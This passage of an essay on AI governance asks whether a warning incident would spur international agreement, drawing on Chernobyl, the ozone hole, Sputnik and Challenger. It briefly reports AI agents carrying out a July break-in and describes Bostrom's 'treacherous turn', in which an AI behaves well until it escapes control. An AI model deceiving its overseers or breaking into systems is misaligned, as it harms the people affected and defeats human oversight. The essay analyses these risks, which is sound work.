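The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 met these conditions unusually well. Fallout reached much of Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. Within five months, governments adopted conventions on early notification and assistance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 harmed no other country and led to no treaty, but it prompted American companies to set up a system for inspecting one another's plants, which became the model for a worldwide system after Chernobyl. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions, but the agreement that followed took more than three years to negotiate, has no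 direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

Governments had scheduled the Montreal negotiations before they heard of the ozone hole, so the hole is a better example of preparation than of shock, though people who make this argument often count it among the successes. The list of conditions comes from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is only a rough guide. By this guide, preparation for AI is poor. Investigators could trace the July break-in to particular models, but no international body has the standing in AI that the atomic agency had in nuclear power, and the leading countries are competing.

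A shock can also push governments in the opposite direction. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States spent far more on science and education to catch up, rather than seeking to slow the development of rockets. An alarming demonstration of AI by one country might persuade its rivals to move faster.

Others expect people to get used to incidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on several flights before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Because each flight returned safely, they came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process she called the "normalisation of deviance". The same may have happened at OpenAI, where staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and advised that the test could continue. The public could get used to AI incidents in a similar way if a new one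 happened every few months with no lasting consequences.

A more serious possibility is that the clear warning would come too late. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops behaving well once nobody can control it. Such a system would give no small warnings. The agents in the July break-in were much less careful and left records that two companies could compare, so at least some systems reveal their misbehaviour early. On the podcast, Solomon asked a related question, how hard a mistake would be to "unwind". By the time anyone reported the Antarctic hole, much of the chlorine that would deepen it was already in the air or on its way there.

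### Whether there is a harm to measure

All these arguments assume that AI could cause a catastrophe, which some critics deny or consider too uncertain to guide policy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday and more of present dangers. Many ordinary people agree. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent of Americans supported the 2023 statement on extinction, but Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4 per cent of opponents' answers rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Other opponents said AI was not yet a threat or that different problems were more urgent.

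The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more technical objection that forecasters' probabilities of extinction by AI are guesses, because there are no past cases to calculate them from and no tested theory to derive them from. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate AI risk, but it cannot determine how much to spend on prevention or which controls would work.

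Rowland and Molina had not measured any ozone loss in 1974, but they could measure the relevant reactions in a laboratory and calculate roughly how much ozone would disappear and at what height. Scientists could then check those predictions with instruments, and they found that the predicted height was wrong. People who fear losing control of AI can point to tests and incidents that fit their argument, but they have made few predictions that specify a quantity and a date and that both they and their critics would accept as a fair test.
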